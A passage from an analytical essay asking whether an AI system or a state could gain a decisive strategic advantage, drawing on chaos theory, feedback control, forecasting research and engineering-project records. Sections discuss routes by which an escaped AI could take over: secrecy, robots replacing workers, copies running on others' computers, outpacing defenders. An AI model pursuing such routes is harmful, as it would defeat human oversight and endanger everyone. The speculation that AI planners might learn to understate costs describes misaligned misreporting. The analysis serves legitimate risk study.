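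Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways round most of these limits in time. Researchers could, for example, develop laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments. He notes that people had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay came from a missing idea, and he thinks that with more clever researchers such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. In the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter allowed that there may be some hard limits. For most of Amodei's bottlenecks, though, the commenter doubted that anyone could be confident that they cannot be sped up or avoided, given that AI might put many times more thought into a problem than our whole civilisation has put into any topic so far.

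That is a fair warning against treating today's obstacles as permanent. But it gives little indication of how long removing them would take, which matters because a builder with a temporary lead over rivals has limited time.

### AI engineers and AI chief executives

Barak and Edelman give the most developed argument that AI's advantage would shrink in these domains. Humans will have AI tools too, but discussions of takeover usually pit a superintelligence against unaided humans. Barak and Edelman instead imagine a firm run entirely by AI systems competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and ask which would win.

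Barak and Edelman then divide work according to how soon someone can judge the result. An engineer can test whether a bridge design will hold before anyone builds it, and a programmer can run a piece of software. They call goals like these short-term, even if the work takes a while. But nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

A better forecaster beats a worse one only up to the prediction horizon. Beyond it, both might as well use a simple rule of thumb, such as the average temperature for the time of year. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and advises people not to waste effort on questions that are very easy or hopeless. Intelligence helps most on the questions in between, and Barak and Edelman place engineering, law and medicine there.

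Barak and Edelman conclude from this that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. To be worth having, the AI chief executive would need strategies that people could not have found or even understood. They compare such a strategy to a chess program giving up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The only explanation for the move is an enormous tree of possible moves, and a company's directors would likewise have to follow the AI's strategy blindly. The tree is reliable in chess because the rules never change, but in business an unexpected event can make most of its branches useless.

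They apply the same reasoning to Bostrom's six superpowers. Hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who don't usually run countries. An AI system's progress in improving other AI systems may depend mainly on buying more hardware. On social manipulation, they note that being cleverer than a dog doesn't make it easy to take away its bone. This last comparison seems weak because people, unlike dogs, can follow arguments and believe false promises, which confidence tricksters exploit.

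Barak and Edelman support their claim about leaders with data that Dal Bó and colleagues took from the Swedish army's entrance tests. The table gives the average cognitive score of men in several occupations, in standard deviations above the mean for all men tested, and their average yearly earnings.

| Occupation | Score above the mean | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
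| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman infer that people don't become successful leaders by processing information quickly, which they expect to be AI's main advantage. If they did, Barak and Edelman say, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They add that firms pay their bosses so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if that helped.

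The data don't strongly support this. Doctors are also nowhere near the top 0.1%, so the same reasoning would imply that information processing isn't the key to medicine, which Barak and Edelman count among the jobs where it matters most. The difference between doctors and the heads of large firms is also small. The doctors' average score was higher than those of about 88% of the men tested, and the large-firm average was higher than those of about 80%. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-range, so on their account the scores should fall as firms get larger.

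Selection could explain much of the pattern. Medical schools choose people by their marks, while a chief executive also needs charm, ambition and often the right family. Heninger and Johnson made a similar point for AI Impacts. If leaders are chosen for charisma at the expense of some intelligence, that would explain the Swedish figures without a special theory about time horizons. Heninger and Johnson also corrected the theory, noting that even in a chaotic system it is difficult to find good rules of thumb and know when to use them. The best possible performance may therefore still demand great skill, though a little more intelligence helps less at long range.

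On Heninger and Johnson's account, the gap between AI and human leaders is smaller than one might expect, but nobody has shown that it is near zero. Under the pinball formula, a forecaster who measures a thousand times more precisely than a rival can predict about four more bounces. Both can forecast the first few bounces, and a little later neither can, so the more precise forecaster has an advantage only in between. A player with that narrow advantage on every shot might still do well. Heninger and Johnson also point out that humans are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and an AI chief executive could be better at all of those.

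### What the argument grants to engineering

Barak and Edelman agree that an AI engineer may well dominate a human one. So their conclusion that no AI system would dominate the world requires that better-than-human engineering isn't enough for dominance, at least when both sides have it. In their thought experiment, both firms have AI engineers, and the outcome depends on which firm is better led. If one firm had far better engineers than the other, the quality of its chief executive might hardly matter.

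The review in Understanding AI relies on the same assumption. Anyone who plays chess against a program can win about half the time by running a copy of the program and following its advice. The reviewer expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly cleverer than the cleverest people, and rivals to release similar systems within a few months. People could then ask those systems for help against one that had gone wrong. For the reviewer, the question is whether the best AI will be much cleverer than humans advised by the second-best AI.

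If the gap is a few months, this is a good reply to the idea that an AI could defeat everyone. It's weaker if the leading system can widen the gap by improving itself, or if its owners keep it secret. The reviewer adds that a rogue AI would begin with a huge material disadvantage against governments and large companies, whereas chess players begin with equal pieces. That is a strong point about a rogue system, but it doesn't apply to one working for a government. Barak and Edelman say they aren't writing about people who use AI to make war. Even if they are right about everything else, a state led by an ordinary politician might still gain a decisive strategic advantage if it had much better AI engineers than its rivals.

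Another way to defend the necessity argument is to count the abilities a conqueror would need. In the EA Forum discussion of *The bullseye framework my case against AI doom*, one participant lists abilities that include research, engineering, running large organisations and communicating with people. Another replies that a conqueror would have to be close to the best at every one. It's very unlikely that any human could be, so the second participant thinks an AI system is very unlikely to be either. If five abilities were independent and a system had an even chance of reaching the top in each, it would have about a 3% chance of reaching the top in all five. But the abilities may not be independent. The first participant thinks taking control over humans has much in common with running a multinational company, which people will want AI systems to be able to do. The firms that sell AI would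 then be training it in politics and organisation as well as engineering.

### Ways round the dependences

Supporters of the engineering path reply that an actor could avoid these dependences by moving too fast for anyone to respond, working in secret, replacing workers with robots, and replacing suppliers with its own mines and factories.

Clausewitz thought war could reach its pure, unrestrained form only if it came without any prelude, consisted of one decisive blow or several at once, and had a final result. He thought no real war met these conditions. A secret and sudden takeover by a superintelligence would be an attempt to meet all three, since a decisive strategic advantage is as final a result as anyone could have. Clausewitz also wrote that war is never "the action of a living force upon a lifeless mass", because without resistance there would be no war, but those who expect a superintelligence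 to win easily expect it to meet almost no resistance.

A plan that finishes before the prediction horizon loses little to chaos. If governments need a week to agree on a response and the decisive steps take a day, their disagreements and changes of mind don't affect the result. But only the final steps can be this quick. Binder estimated that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time, and a builder who needs a large industry has to coexist with other countries while it grows. Governments can also prepare some responses in advance, and one that already has nuclear missiles on alert doesn't need a week to respond.

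Secrecy removes the need for permission and delays resistance, but the builder then has to outwit intelligence agencies, customs officers, journalists and its suppliers' accountants, which is itself an adversarial contest. Secrecy also gets harder to keep as the project grows. One reader of the review in Understanding AI wondered whether a superintelligence could do all its evil work with existing energy supplies, or would have to spend a decade fighting the planning system for another 100 gigawatts, as human developers of data centres do. A laboratory that designs pathogens or a piece of software could stay hidden, but an industry that doubles every year probably couldn't. Even a hidden laboratory would have to give up tests that people might notice.

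Robots may change politics more than anything in the other replies. Every ruler so far has needed other people to work, collect taxes and carry weapons, and those people can strike, leak secrets or refuse to shoot. A ruler with enough robots would need far fewer people, which would remove much of the uncertainty inside the country. Uncertainty from outside would remain, because the robots have to be kept on some state's territory, other states can attack them, and the first ones will come from factories that belong to someone else.

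A builder with its own supply chain would no longer depend on markets. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's figures, but a mineral can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of costs. If the only good deposit lies in another country, the builder has to trade, find a substitute or invade. The builder also has to plan a whole economy without prices from outside. Amodei suspects that running an economy from the centre is a bit like controlling a chaotic system, and that people have to manage most of it locally. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to him that this may be changing, because companies like Walmart and Uber have so much data that they may understand their customers better than any decentralised process could. An economy of robots might be even simpler to plan, because it has no customers to please.

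The replies conflict with one another. A builder who wants to be self-sufficient needs years of large, visible construction, which rules out secrecy and gives others time to act. To move faster, the builder has to buy what others already make, and so depends on their willingness to sell. Stealing chips or taking over other people's computers avoids both problems for a while, but someone may notice.

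The remaining dependences also vary with who is building. An AI system that has escaped its owners has to acquire everything it needs while hiding. A company has money and suppliers, but its government can take it over. A large state already has land, taxes, an army and the power to grant itself permits, so it can do without most of the deals the others would need. It still has to contend with other states, which can threaten to bomb its factories and are likely to watch them more closely than they would a company's.

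## The case that chaotic domains can be steered without long-range forecasts

Some people accept that a decisive strategic advantage depends on war, politics and markets, and that nobody can forecast these far ahead, but they deny that this would stop someone from gaining one. An actor could instead rely on feedback control, which means repeatedly measuring and correcting. A driver can't forecast the traffic on a long journey, but arrives by watching the road and steering. If power in chaotic domains comes from correction, an AI system that notices changes sooner and reacts faster could dominate even if it predicted the world hardly better than we do.

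### How good players beat an unpredictable table

Heninger concluded that there is a limit to how well anyone can play pinball, because errors grow at least fivefold with every bounce. In the same essay, he explains how some people still play far better than others. A professional catches the ball with the flippers, then aims it up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers. Each catch removes most of the accumulated error, so the player never needs to know where the ball will be twenty bounces later.

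Heninger took this as support for his conclusion, because professionals have to avoid the chaotic part of the table, while his critics took it as a refutation. One critic claims that the best players can keep a ball in play for days, stopping mainly because they get tired. The critics seem right about pinball, since the limit on forecasting does not limit the score to a comparable degree. But Heninger adds that such games are boring, and guesses that designers made some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back. A designer does this once, when building the machine, whereas an enemy general would keep reintroducing chaos throughout the war and would try to find out how the other side was avoiding it.

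The critics also think the argument from chaos is too broad, since it would rule out ambitious human plans that have succeeded. Health workers had wiped out smallpox by 1980, despite wars and coups that they couldn't have forecast. In the later years of the campaign they relied less on mass vaccination and more on feedback control, searching for outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each one.

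To argue that humans already get most of the possible benefit of planning, a defender would have to show that the limit is only slightly above current human performance, yet high enough to allow the progress people expect over the next century. The defender would also have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering the chaotic systems.

The critics' examples also have a weakness. Smallpox could not learn of the vaccinators' plans and act to counter them, and no human planner has achieved complete world domination. Human success shows that people can reach large goals in an unpredictable world, but not that world domination is achievable.

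### Holding a chaotic system with small pushes

Pinball professionals leave the chaotic region as fast as they can. A conqueror might have to stay in one, so it matters whether anyone can control a system while it is chaotic. In the early 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control unstable processes with small pushes in the right places. The physicist Freeman Dyson disagreed in lectures in 1985, claiming that chaotic motion is generally "neither predictable nor controllable", because a small push only leads to some other chaotic motion. According to *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000), Dyson's view was the accepted wisdom until 1990. That year, *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to control a chaotic system with small pushes, as von Neumann had hoped.

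A chaotic system never settles into a repeating cycle, but its path typically winds among infinitely many unstable cycles. From time to time the system comes close to one, follows it for a while and drifts off. Ott and colleagues' method is to pick one of these existing cycles and keep the system near it.

The controller first records how the system behaves. A long series of measurements of one quantity is enough to locate some of the shorter cycles, so the controller doesn't need equations. From the same record, it estimates the directions in which the system approaches the chosen cycle and the directions in which it escapes when nearby. It also measures how far a slight change in one adjustable setting shifts the cycle. It then waits until the system happens to come close and changes the setting just enough to put the next state on an approaching direction, and the system moves towards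 the cycle by itself. Dubé and Després compare this to bringing a ball bearing to rest on a saddle.

They demonstrate the idea with the logistic map, which biologists use as a toy model of an animal population:

next year's x = r x (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of the largest possible one, and r is a growth rate. When r is 3.8, the population varies chaotically. It would stay constant at x = 0.737, but any small deviation from that value grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, alternating between too high and too low. A deviation of 0.0001 exceeds 0.1 in about 12 years.

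Suppose a warden can adjust r a little each year. Near the constant value, raising r by a small amount raises next year's population by 0.194 times that amount. An excess of d this year would become a shortfall of 1.8d next year, so the warden cancels it by raising r by 1.8d/0.194, or about 9.3d. For an excess of 0.0001, that means raising r by less than 0.001. Dubé and Després used corrections like these to hold the population on cycles of one, two, four, five and seven steps in turn, for 2,000 steps each, without changing r by more than a tenth of a percent.

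The chaos made this easier. If the population had been following a stable cycle, such small changes in r would only have shifted the cycle slightly. Ott and colleagues even suggest building chaos into machines that have to do several jobs, so that small adjustments can switch them from one job to another. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to hold a chaotic laboratory system on either of two cycles and to switch between them at will.

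The method has limits that matter outside the laboratory. The controller can choose only among cycles that the system already contains. It also has to wait for the system to come close to the chosen cycle, and Ott and colleagues show that halving the permitted push more than doubles the average wait. Researchers have looked for ways to steer the system to the target sooner, a task that *The control of chaos*, a review of the field, calls the targeting problem. Noise can also knock the system off its cycle, which restarts the wait, and the method doesn't work if this happens often.

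All this assumes the system keeps returning to roughly the same states. A population in a model does this forever. It's much less clear that international politics does, and a world under one actor's complete control would be a new state.

### Nudges that grow

Some people have concluded from sensitive dependence that a clever agent could get what it wanted with tiny, well-chosen nudges, since tiny differences have huge effects. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay proposed calling chaotic systems "steerable systems" for this reason.

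In the pinball example, moving the ball by 2 cm ten bounces from now takes a nudge of about 2 cm/5¹⁰, or two billionths of a metre. But an error of that size in the player's measurement of the ball's position would also grow to 2 cm over those ten bounces, so the nudge works only if the player has measured the position to within much less than two billionths of a metre. A single nudge therefore can't usefully reach beyond the prediction horizon. The commenter who proposed the name agreed that steering needs a certain precision of measurement and modelling, and claimed only that some finite precision would be enough if the agent can keep influencing the system.

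Another commenter accepted this "only with ongoing intervention", since a chaotic system soon stops doing what the controller wanted after the controller loses contact with it. The same would apply to manipulating people, if human minds are chaotic in the relevant way. One reader found this mildly reassuring, because if a weakly superintelligent system couldn't make lasting changes to someone's mind, a nature retreat would clear its influence. The reader called that condition "a big if", and con artists do sometimes make such changes.

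### How much a controller has to know

A controller that keeps intervening needs far less precision than one that acts once. Suppose a player can correct the ball's path after every bounce but can't see the ball, and instead receives one message from a camera each time, chosen from a fixed list. If the ball is somewhere in a strip 6 mm wide, a list of six messages is enough to tell the player which millimetre it is in. The player corrects for the middle of that millimetre, which leaves 1 mm of uncertainty, and the next bounce stretches this to 5 mm. Because 5 mm is less than the original 6 mm, the player can continue indefinitely. A list of four messages would leave 1.5 mm of uncertainty, which the bounce would stretch to 7.5 mm, and the player would soon lose the ball.

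Control theorists have turned this reasoning into the data-rate theorem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, summarise it as a requirement that information reach the controller at least as fast as the system's instability expands. For a linear system, where effects are proportional to causes, the minimum rate is

R = Σ log₂ |λᵢ| bits per step

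where each λᵢ is the factor by which an error grows in one of the unstable directions. A pinball error that grows fivefold per bounce has one such direction, so the player needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce. Since five is the smallest growth factor in Heninger's calculation, the true figure is a little higher.

If the list of messages has a fixed length, the player needs slightly more than this minimum. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the shortest workable list has one more message than the growth factor rounded down, even with random disturbances of any size. For pinball that means six messages. For the population in the logistic map, near its constant value, the growth factor is 1.8, so two messages are enough. The warden needs to know only whether there are too many or too few animals, apart from an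 occasional check that the population hasn't moved far from that value.

These rates are low. A ball moving at a metre per second bounces about 20 times a second in Heninger's layout, so the player needs about 46 bits a second, while even a heavily compressed phone call uses thousands. Forecasting 100 bounces in advance takes the same information per bounce, 232 bits in total, but the player has to obtain all of it at the start instead of gathering it over 100 rough measurements, as a player using feedback does. That means measuring the launch to about 70 more decimal places than the forecast, which is physically impossible.

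Once a controller has enough information, more of it adds little. Suppose each bounce adds a fresh error of up to 0.1 mm, and the list contains M messages. Then the ball's distance from its intended path settles at no more than 0.1/(1 − 5/M) mm, which is 0.6 mm for six messages, 0.2 mm for ten and 0.105 mm for a hundred. A player with any of these lists keeps the ball in play. A controller of modest ability may therefore do well enough, so although feedback helps a superintelligence cope with chaos, it may not favour the cleverest side.

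But even a clever controller will fail if it has too little information. The classical theorem sets a minimum information rate for the communication link and assumes that the sensors see the system perfectly. Li and colleagues proved that the same minimum applies to the sensors, so no method of estimation or control can make up for measurements that carry too little information about the unstable directions. An AI system that wanted to steer a war would therefore need sources on the enemy's side, however intelligent it was. The minimum rates for separate unstable directions add up, so a system that can go wrong in many separate ways takes more information to control.

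The formula gives only a rough guide to anything as complicated as a war. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues studied systems whose effects aren't proportional to their causes. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that the formula still gives the rate needed to hold such a system at one point, but that keeping it inside a region, or bringing it back from anywhere, is a fundamentally different problem. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026), which studies walking machines, warns that after a fault a system can remain perfectly predictable while it follows the wrong path. This applies equally to governments. Nobody seems to have worked out the minimum rate for an election, or even what would count as a step.

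### When short forecasts are enough

Barak and Edelman argue against AI chief executives because they think extra intelligence adds little to long-range strategy. But a good strategist may not need to forecast far ahead. In *Prediction* (2021), the economists Millner and Heyen asked how much long-run forecasts are worth to someone who can change course as new information arrives.

In their model, a decision-maker chooses a number each period, such as how much a firm produces. Each period also has a best value, which nobody knows for certain beforehand. The decision-maker loses half the square of the distance between the choice and the best value, plus α/2 times the square of any change from the previous period's choice. Because the change is squared, one jump of 10 units adds ten times as much loss as ten steps of 1 unit. Early warnings are therefore valuable, which seems to favour long-run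 forecasts.

Every period, the decision-maker also receives a new forecast of every future period. In their 2018 working paper, Millner and Heyen imagine giving this person a fixed budget of accuracy to divide among forecasts of different lengths. Most of it goes to forecasts one to four periods ahead. Even when change is very expensive, forecasts more than ten periods ahead get a very small share, because the decision-maker will have accurate short-range forecasts of those periods once they are closer. Valuing each forecast in isolation ignores this, and often makes the long-range ones look more valuable because they have more uncertainty to remove.

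The best policy in the model also gives distant periods little weight. When α is 3, which Millner and Heyen regard as fairly large, and the decision-maker discounts each period by 5%, the best new choice is a weighted average of the old choice, at 58%, the best guess for the current period, at 19%, and the best guesses for later periods. Each later period gets about 55% of the weight of the one before, so the period ten steps ahead counts for about one four-hundredth as much as the present. Knowing nothing about that period would hardly change the decision-maker's behavior.

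A "period" in the model is the time between forecast updates, so it might be a day for weather or three months for inflation. In *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), an interview for the American Economic Association, Millner advised planners to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust". The article contrasts these planners with farmers, who have one chance to choose the season's crop and do need to know the weather months ahead.

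The model's assumptions are strong when applied to conquest. A mistake of a given size does the same harm whatever the circumstances, so the model has no catastrophes. What happens in one period gives no information about another. Most importantly, the environment doesn't react to the decision-maker. Millner and Heyen themselves note that their lessons apply less to large entities whose actions strongly affect the uncertainties they face, and a state trying to dominate the world seems as clear an example as any.

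Even where the model applies, it doesn't clearly favour the superintelligence. Barak and Edelman expect people to have excellent AI tools for short-term tasks. If short-range forecasts provide most of the benefit, human leaders with those tools will get most of it too. Anyone who uses Millner and Heyen against Barak and Edelman therefore also has to explain why one side would have much better short-range forecasts or act on them much faster.

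### Where feedback fails

Feedback fails if noticing, deciding and acting take too long. The controller has to act before an error outgrows the largest one it can correct, so the formula for the prediction horizon also gives the longest workable delay, with Δ as that largest error. Each correction has to be made within that time, but the whole plan can run past it. In pinball, someone who measures the ball to a tenth of a millimetre has about three bounces, or 0.15 seconds, to respond. People take around 0.2 seconds to react to something they see, so they can't steer a ball among the disks, though a fast machine with a camera and a magnet might.

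Fast corrections can therefore substitute for long-range forecasts. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is highly unstable, and engineers confine it with control systems that rely on speed rather than sophistication. Some systems can be stabilized without any measurements. A pendulum 20 cm long will balance upside down if its pivot shakes up and down by 1 cm either way more than about 32 times a second, and rapid shaking can hold a double pendulum upright too.

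An AI system that thinks 100 times faster than a person would have a large advantage wherever thinking takes up most of the delay, but it often doesn't. If a government needs three days to decide on a policy and 30 days to see the results, a system that decides 100 times faster shortens the loop from 33 days to about 30. Some results take much longer to appear, and someone who chooses the wrong kind of power station may not find out for years.

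A controller also needs enough strength. Suppose each bounce multiplies the ball's distance from its path by five, and the player can then move the ball by at most 4 mm. If the ball is 1 mm off, the bounce takes it to 5 mm and the player can bring it back to 1 mm. If it is 2 mm off, the bounce takes it to 10 mm and the player can only bring it back to 6 mm. After that the player can't recover it, even knowing exactly where it is. A system that detects a coup in time but has no loyal soldiers nearby would fail for the same reason. Ott and colleagues can use tiny pushes only because they can wait until the chaotic system is close to where they want it, and an actor with a temporary lead may not have time to wait.

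Some moves can't be corrected afterwards. A released pathogen, a declaration of war and a discovered plot are more like the farmer's crop than the firm's production level. Small risks of this kind accumulate. If a project runs a 1% risk each month of a mistake it can't recover from, it has only about a 30% chance of lasting ten years, however well it corrects its other mistakes.

Opponents make corrections too. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay, reconsidering the idea of steering chaotic systems with small nudges, wrote that "active controllers with tighter feedback loops" can cancel a cleverer agent's nudge with much less intelligence. Suppose an agent nudges a system in which deviations double every hour, then leaves it alone. Without interference, the nudge grows about a thousandfold in ten hours. If a rival checks every hour and removes nine-tenths of any deviation, the nudge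 shrinks to a fifth of its size each hour, and about a ten-millionth of it remains after ten hours. The rival doesn't need to know who nudged the system or why. Rivals can also make themselves harder to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers that the cleverer agent can't influence.

The commenter allowed two exceptions. The agent might reliably disable its rivals, or it might place something inside the system that repairs itself and keeps working towards the agent's goal. In politics, that could be a loyal faction or copies of the AI system running on other people's computers. The argument also assumes that the defenders can respond faster than the attacker. If the attacker's machines respond within seconds and the defenders have to convene a committee, the attacker can cancel the defenders' moves in the same way.

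## How reliably large engineering plans succeed

The engineering path needs builders who can test, fail and try again until the design works. They also need to predict roughly when it will work, because a lead is temporary. Records of past projects show that builders usually get a working result eventually but are bad at predicting the date and the cost.

The reasons large engineering plans fail also matter, because intelligence helps much more with missing knowledge than with chaos, and failures that come from human institutions might disappear if machines replaced the people. Sensitivity to tiny causes seems to explain few of the failures below, though it does occur in engineering, for example in turbulent flow, the crystal form a drug takes, and blackouts that spread across a power grid.

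### Why big projects overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies how large projects go wrong, has collected records of more than 16,000 of them from 136 countries, going back to 1910. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. Only 0.5% kept to time and budget and also delivered the promised benefits, according to Thought Economics' *Bent Flyvbjerg*, which is about one in 17 of those that kept to time and budget.

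These errors are too one-sided to look like chaos. If planners guessed too high as often as too low, about a quarter of projects would meet both their budget and their schedule, even if the two were unrelated. Planners who knew that surprises tend to raise costs would allow for them, and they have had plenty of time to learn. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) summarises figures that Flyvbjerg and a colleague compiled for 1927 to 2013. Every category of project had overruns on average, and the pattern hardly changed. An error this steady is easy to forecast by adding the usual percentage to the estimate.

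Human institutions are a better explanation. In the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg argues that misinformation about costs, schedules, benefits and risks is the norm. Someone who wants a dam has a reason to make it sound cheap until work starts. Even if everyone is honest, a government that picks whichever of ten proposals looks cheapest will probably pick one whose planners were too optimistic. Flyvbjerg (2014) also describes four reasons people are drawn to ever larger projects (political, technological, economic and aesthetic), and only the economic one has much to do with whether a project pays.

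He also blames surprises, writing that managers treat projects as if they existed in a "deterministic Newtonian world of cause, effect, and control" and so set aside too little time and money for unplanned events. People who doubt long plans can fairly cite this, but an unplanned event need not grow the way an error does in pinball if the builder keeps time and stock in reserve.

How much a project overruns depends heavily on its type. According to Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects*, nuclear power stations, hydroelectric dams and the Olympics are among the worst, while roads, wind farms and solar farms overrun much less. Wind and solar projects are highly repeatable. A crew that installs one solar panel badly can do better on the thousands that follow, but the builders of a nuclear power station may discover a mistake only when the concrete has set, and may never build another of the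 same design. This favours the engineering argument, since a self-copying industry consists largely of repetition. However, the first robot factory of each kind would be more like the nuclear power station.

A project can also overrun badly and still work. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, and astronomers now use it every day. *Forecast errors and welfare conclusions based on the Flyvbjerg database* finds from simulations that even forecast errors as large as those Flyvbjerg reports don't necessarily mean the projects left people worse off. It also notes that the database is not freely accessible, so outsiders can't easily check the figures.

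For an actor with a temporary lead, though, an overrun could mean losing that lead. Flyvbjerg calls overruns of up to 50% common. The actor that starts with 1% of world output and doubles its output every year passes everyone else combined in 6.9 years. If every new machine cost 50% more than planned, and the doubling time rose to 18 months as a result, the actor would need 10.6 years. Its rivals would have almost four more years to copy the technology or bomb the factories.

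AI planners might avoid these mistakes, since they have no careers to protect and could study all 16,000 projects before estimating a cost. But if people trained them by rewarding proposals that won approval, they might learn to understate costs just as human promoters do.

### Costs that fall on schedule

The cost of a single project is hard to predict, but the cost of mass-produced goods falls fairly regularly. Since a study of aircraft in 1936, researchers have observed that the unit cost of many products drops by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar rely on this relationship, called an experience curve, when they argue that robot factories would multiply faster and faster.

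How far ahead such curves can be trusted is the subject of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They collected data on 51 products and technologies and pretended to stand at each past year in turn. From the five most recent yearly changes they forecast the later costs, then compared the forecasts with what happened. When production grows at a steady rate, their formula for the expected squared error τ years ahead (measured on the logarithm of the cost) is

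K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly fluctuations around the trend and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate it. The first term comes from new fluctuations that pile up, and the second from having estimated the trend imperfectly. With m = 5, the typical error is 1.1K after one year, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty. If costs fluctuate by about 10% a year, a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of 2.7.

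A forecast that can be off by a factor of 2.7 is not precise, but its error grows only about ninefold between the first year and the twentieth, whereas an error that doubled every year would grow about half a million times. Lafond and colleagues found that the method predicted the size of its errors reasonably well, unlike weather forecasts more than two weeks ahead. The errors come mostly from noise and limited data, and a longer record reduces the part due to limited data.

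The test leaves out factors that matter to a conqueror. It assumes that the forecaster already knows how much factories will produce, which in practice depends on demand, trade and governments. Makers of Covid-19 vaccines, for example, produced billions of doses within about a year of the first approval, but many poor countries still had to wait, partly because of export bans that better factories would not have removed.

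The other omission is why costs fall. Lafond and colleagues found that predicting costs from production usually works no better than assuming they fall by a fixed percentage every year. This is because total production of most products has grown at a steady exponential rate, so the data can't separate the effect of production from the effect of time. They also cite research showing that some technologies improved a lot with little production experience.

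The two rules predict different costs when an actor builds much faster than usual. Suppose costs have fallen by 20% with each doubling of total production, and production has doubled every three years. If an actor starts doubling it every year, costs will fall by almost half in three years under the production rule, but by only 20% under the time rule. The speed of an industrial explosion would depend partly on which rule is right, and nobody has tested the curves under such conditions.

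### Molecules that have to work in the world

Drug developers have a much worse record than makers of solar panels. Roughly nine in ten candidate drugs that enter human trials never win approval, although all of them have passed laboratory and animal tests. Candidates fail most often in the second phase, when doctors first test whether the drug helps a sizeable group of patients. The most common reason is that it doesn't help enough.

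Drug candidates fail mainly because researchers don't understand most diseases well enough to say which molecule will cure them. Institutions also play a part, since companies drop some drugs they expect to sell badly. Chaos is a less likely cause, because it would make the same drug succeed in one large trial and fail in the next for no visible reason. Small trials often disagree, but a drug that does nothing in one large trial will usually do nothing in another.

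A company can still plan around a one-in-ten chance of success by testing many candidates. If the candidates' chances were independent, testing 22 would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The plan fails if the candidates rely on the same mistaken assumption. For about two decades, companies tested one drug after another against amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and nearly all of them failed.

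Could a superintelligence skip the trials and calculate the answer? *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the most ambitious version of this idea, tiny machines that build things atom by atom. It recounts how a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out in the early 2000s to develop diamond mechanosynthesis, in which a controlled tip presses atoms into place. The group hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

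The group first simulated a tip meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but the tip usually took it away again when it pulled back. With the better of two tip designs, this happened in four out of five simulated attempts. In a later, more advanced simulation, the tip left the atoms behind every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. The diamond surface is so hard to image at the atomic scale that the team could not have told whether it had succeeded. None of the calculations about tips had addressed this problem, and titotal thinks it would be almost impossible for a non-specialist to foresee. The team later switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and managed to flip a tiny mechanical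 switch. The main cause of the failure was again missing knowledge, but institutions also contributed, as the project never got the money it had asked for.

The case against replacing experiments with calculation extends beyond one project. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms, but solving them exactly takes far too long for all but the smallest systems, so they use approximations. In one common method, computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and in a more accurate one, with the fourth power. If 100 electrons take a minute by the first method and 100 minutes by the second, 10,000 electrons take about two years and 19,000 years respectively. Even the more accurate method is off by about 8% for the energy gap that determines how well diamond conducts electricity.

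With the fourth-power method, a million times more computing power would let a physicist handle only about 32 times as many electrons, though extra precision helps even less in pinball. A better approximation could also lower the exponent, but nobody knows how good an approximation a superintelligence might find.

Several readers thought titotal had underestimated AI. One pointed out that a patient system could let a simulation run for weeks or months if nobody noticed. Another suggested that engineered bacteria would be deadly enough without any diamond. titotal replied that the essay was about one proposed method and was not meant to refute AI risk. The essay deliberately covers only the next decade or so, without an intelligence explosion. Its estimate that such nanotechnology is at least 60 years away assumes the current rate of research.

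Within those limits, titotal's evidence is strong against any plan that needs an untested nanomachine to work the first time, but much weaker against one that allows for years of experiments. Automated laboratories could speed up those experiments, which now need people to order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment, but titotal notes that building such a system would itself be a massive undertaking. The molecular route may therefore have to wait for robots, and so face the delays of large construction projects.

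### Half a million lines in eleven days

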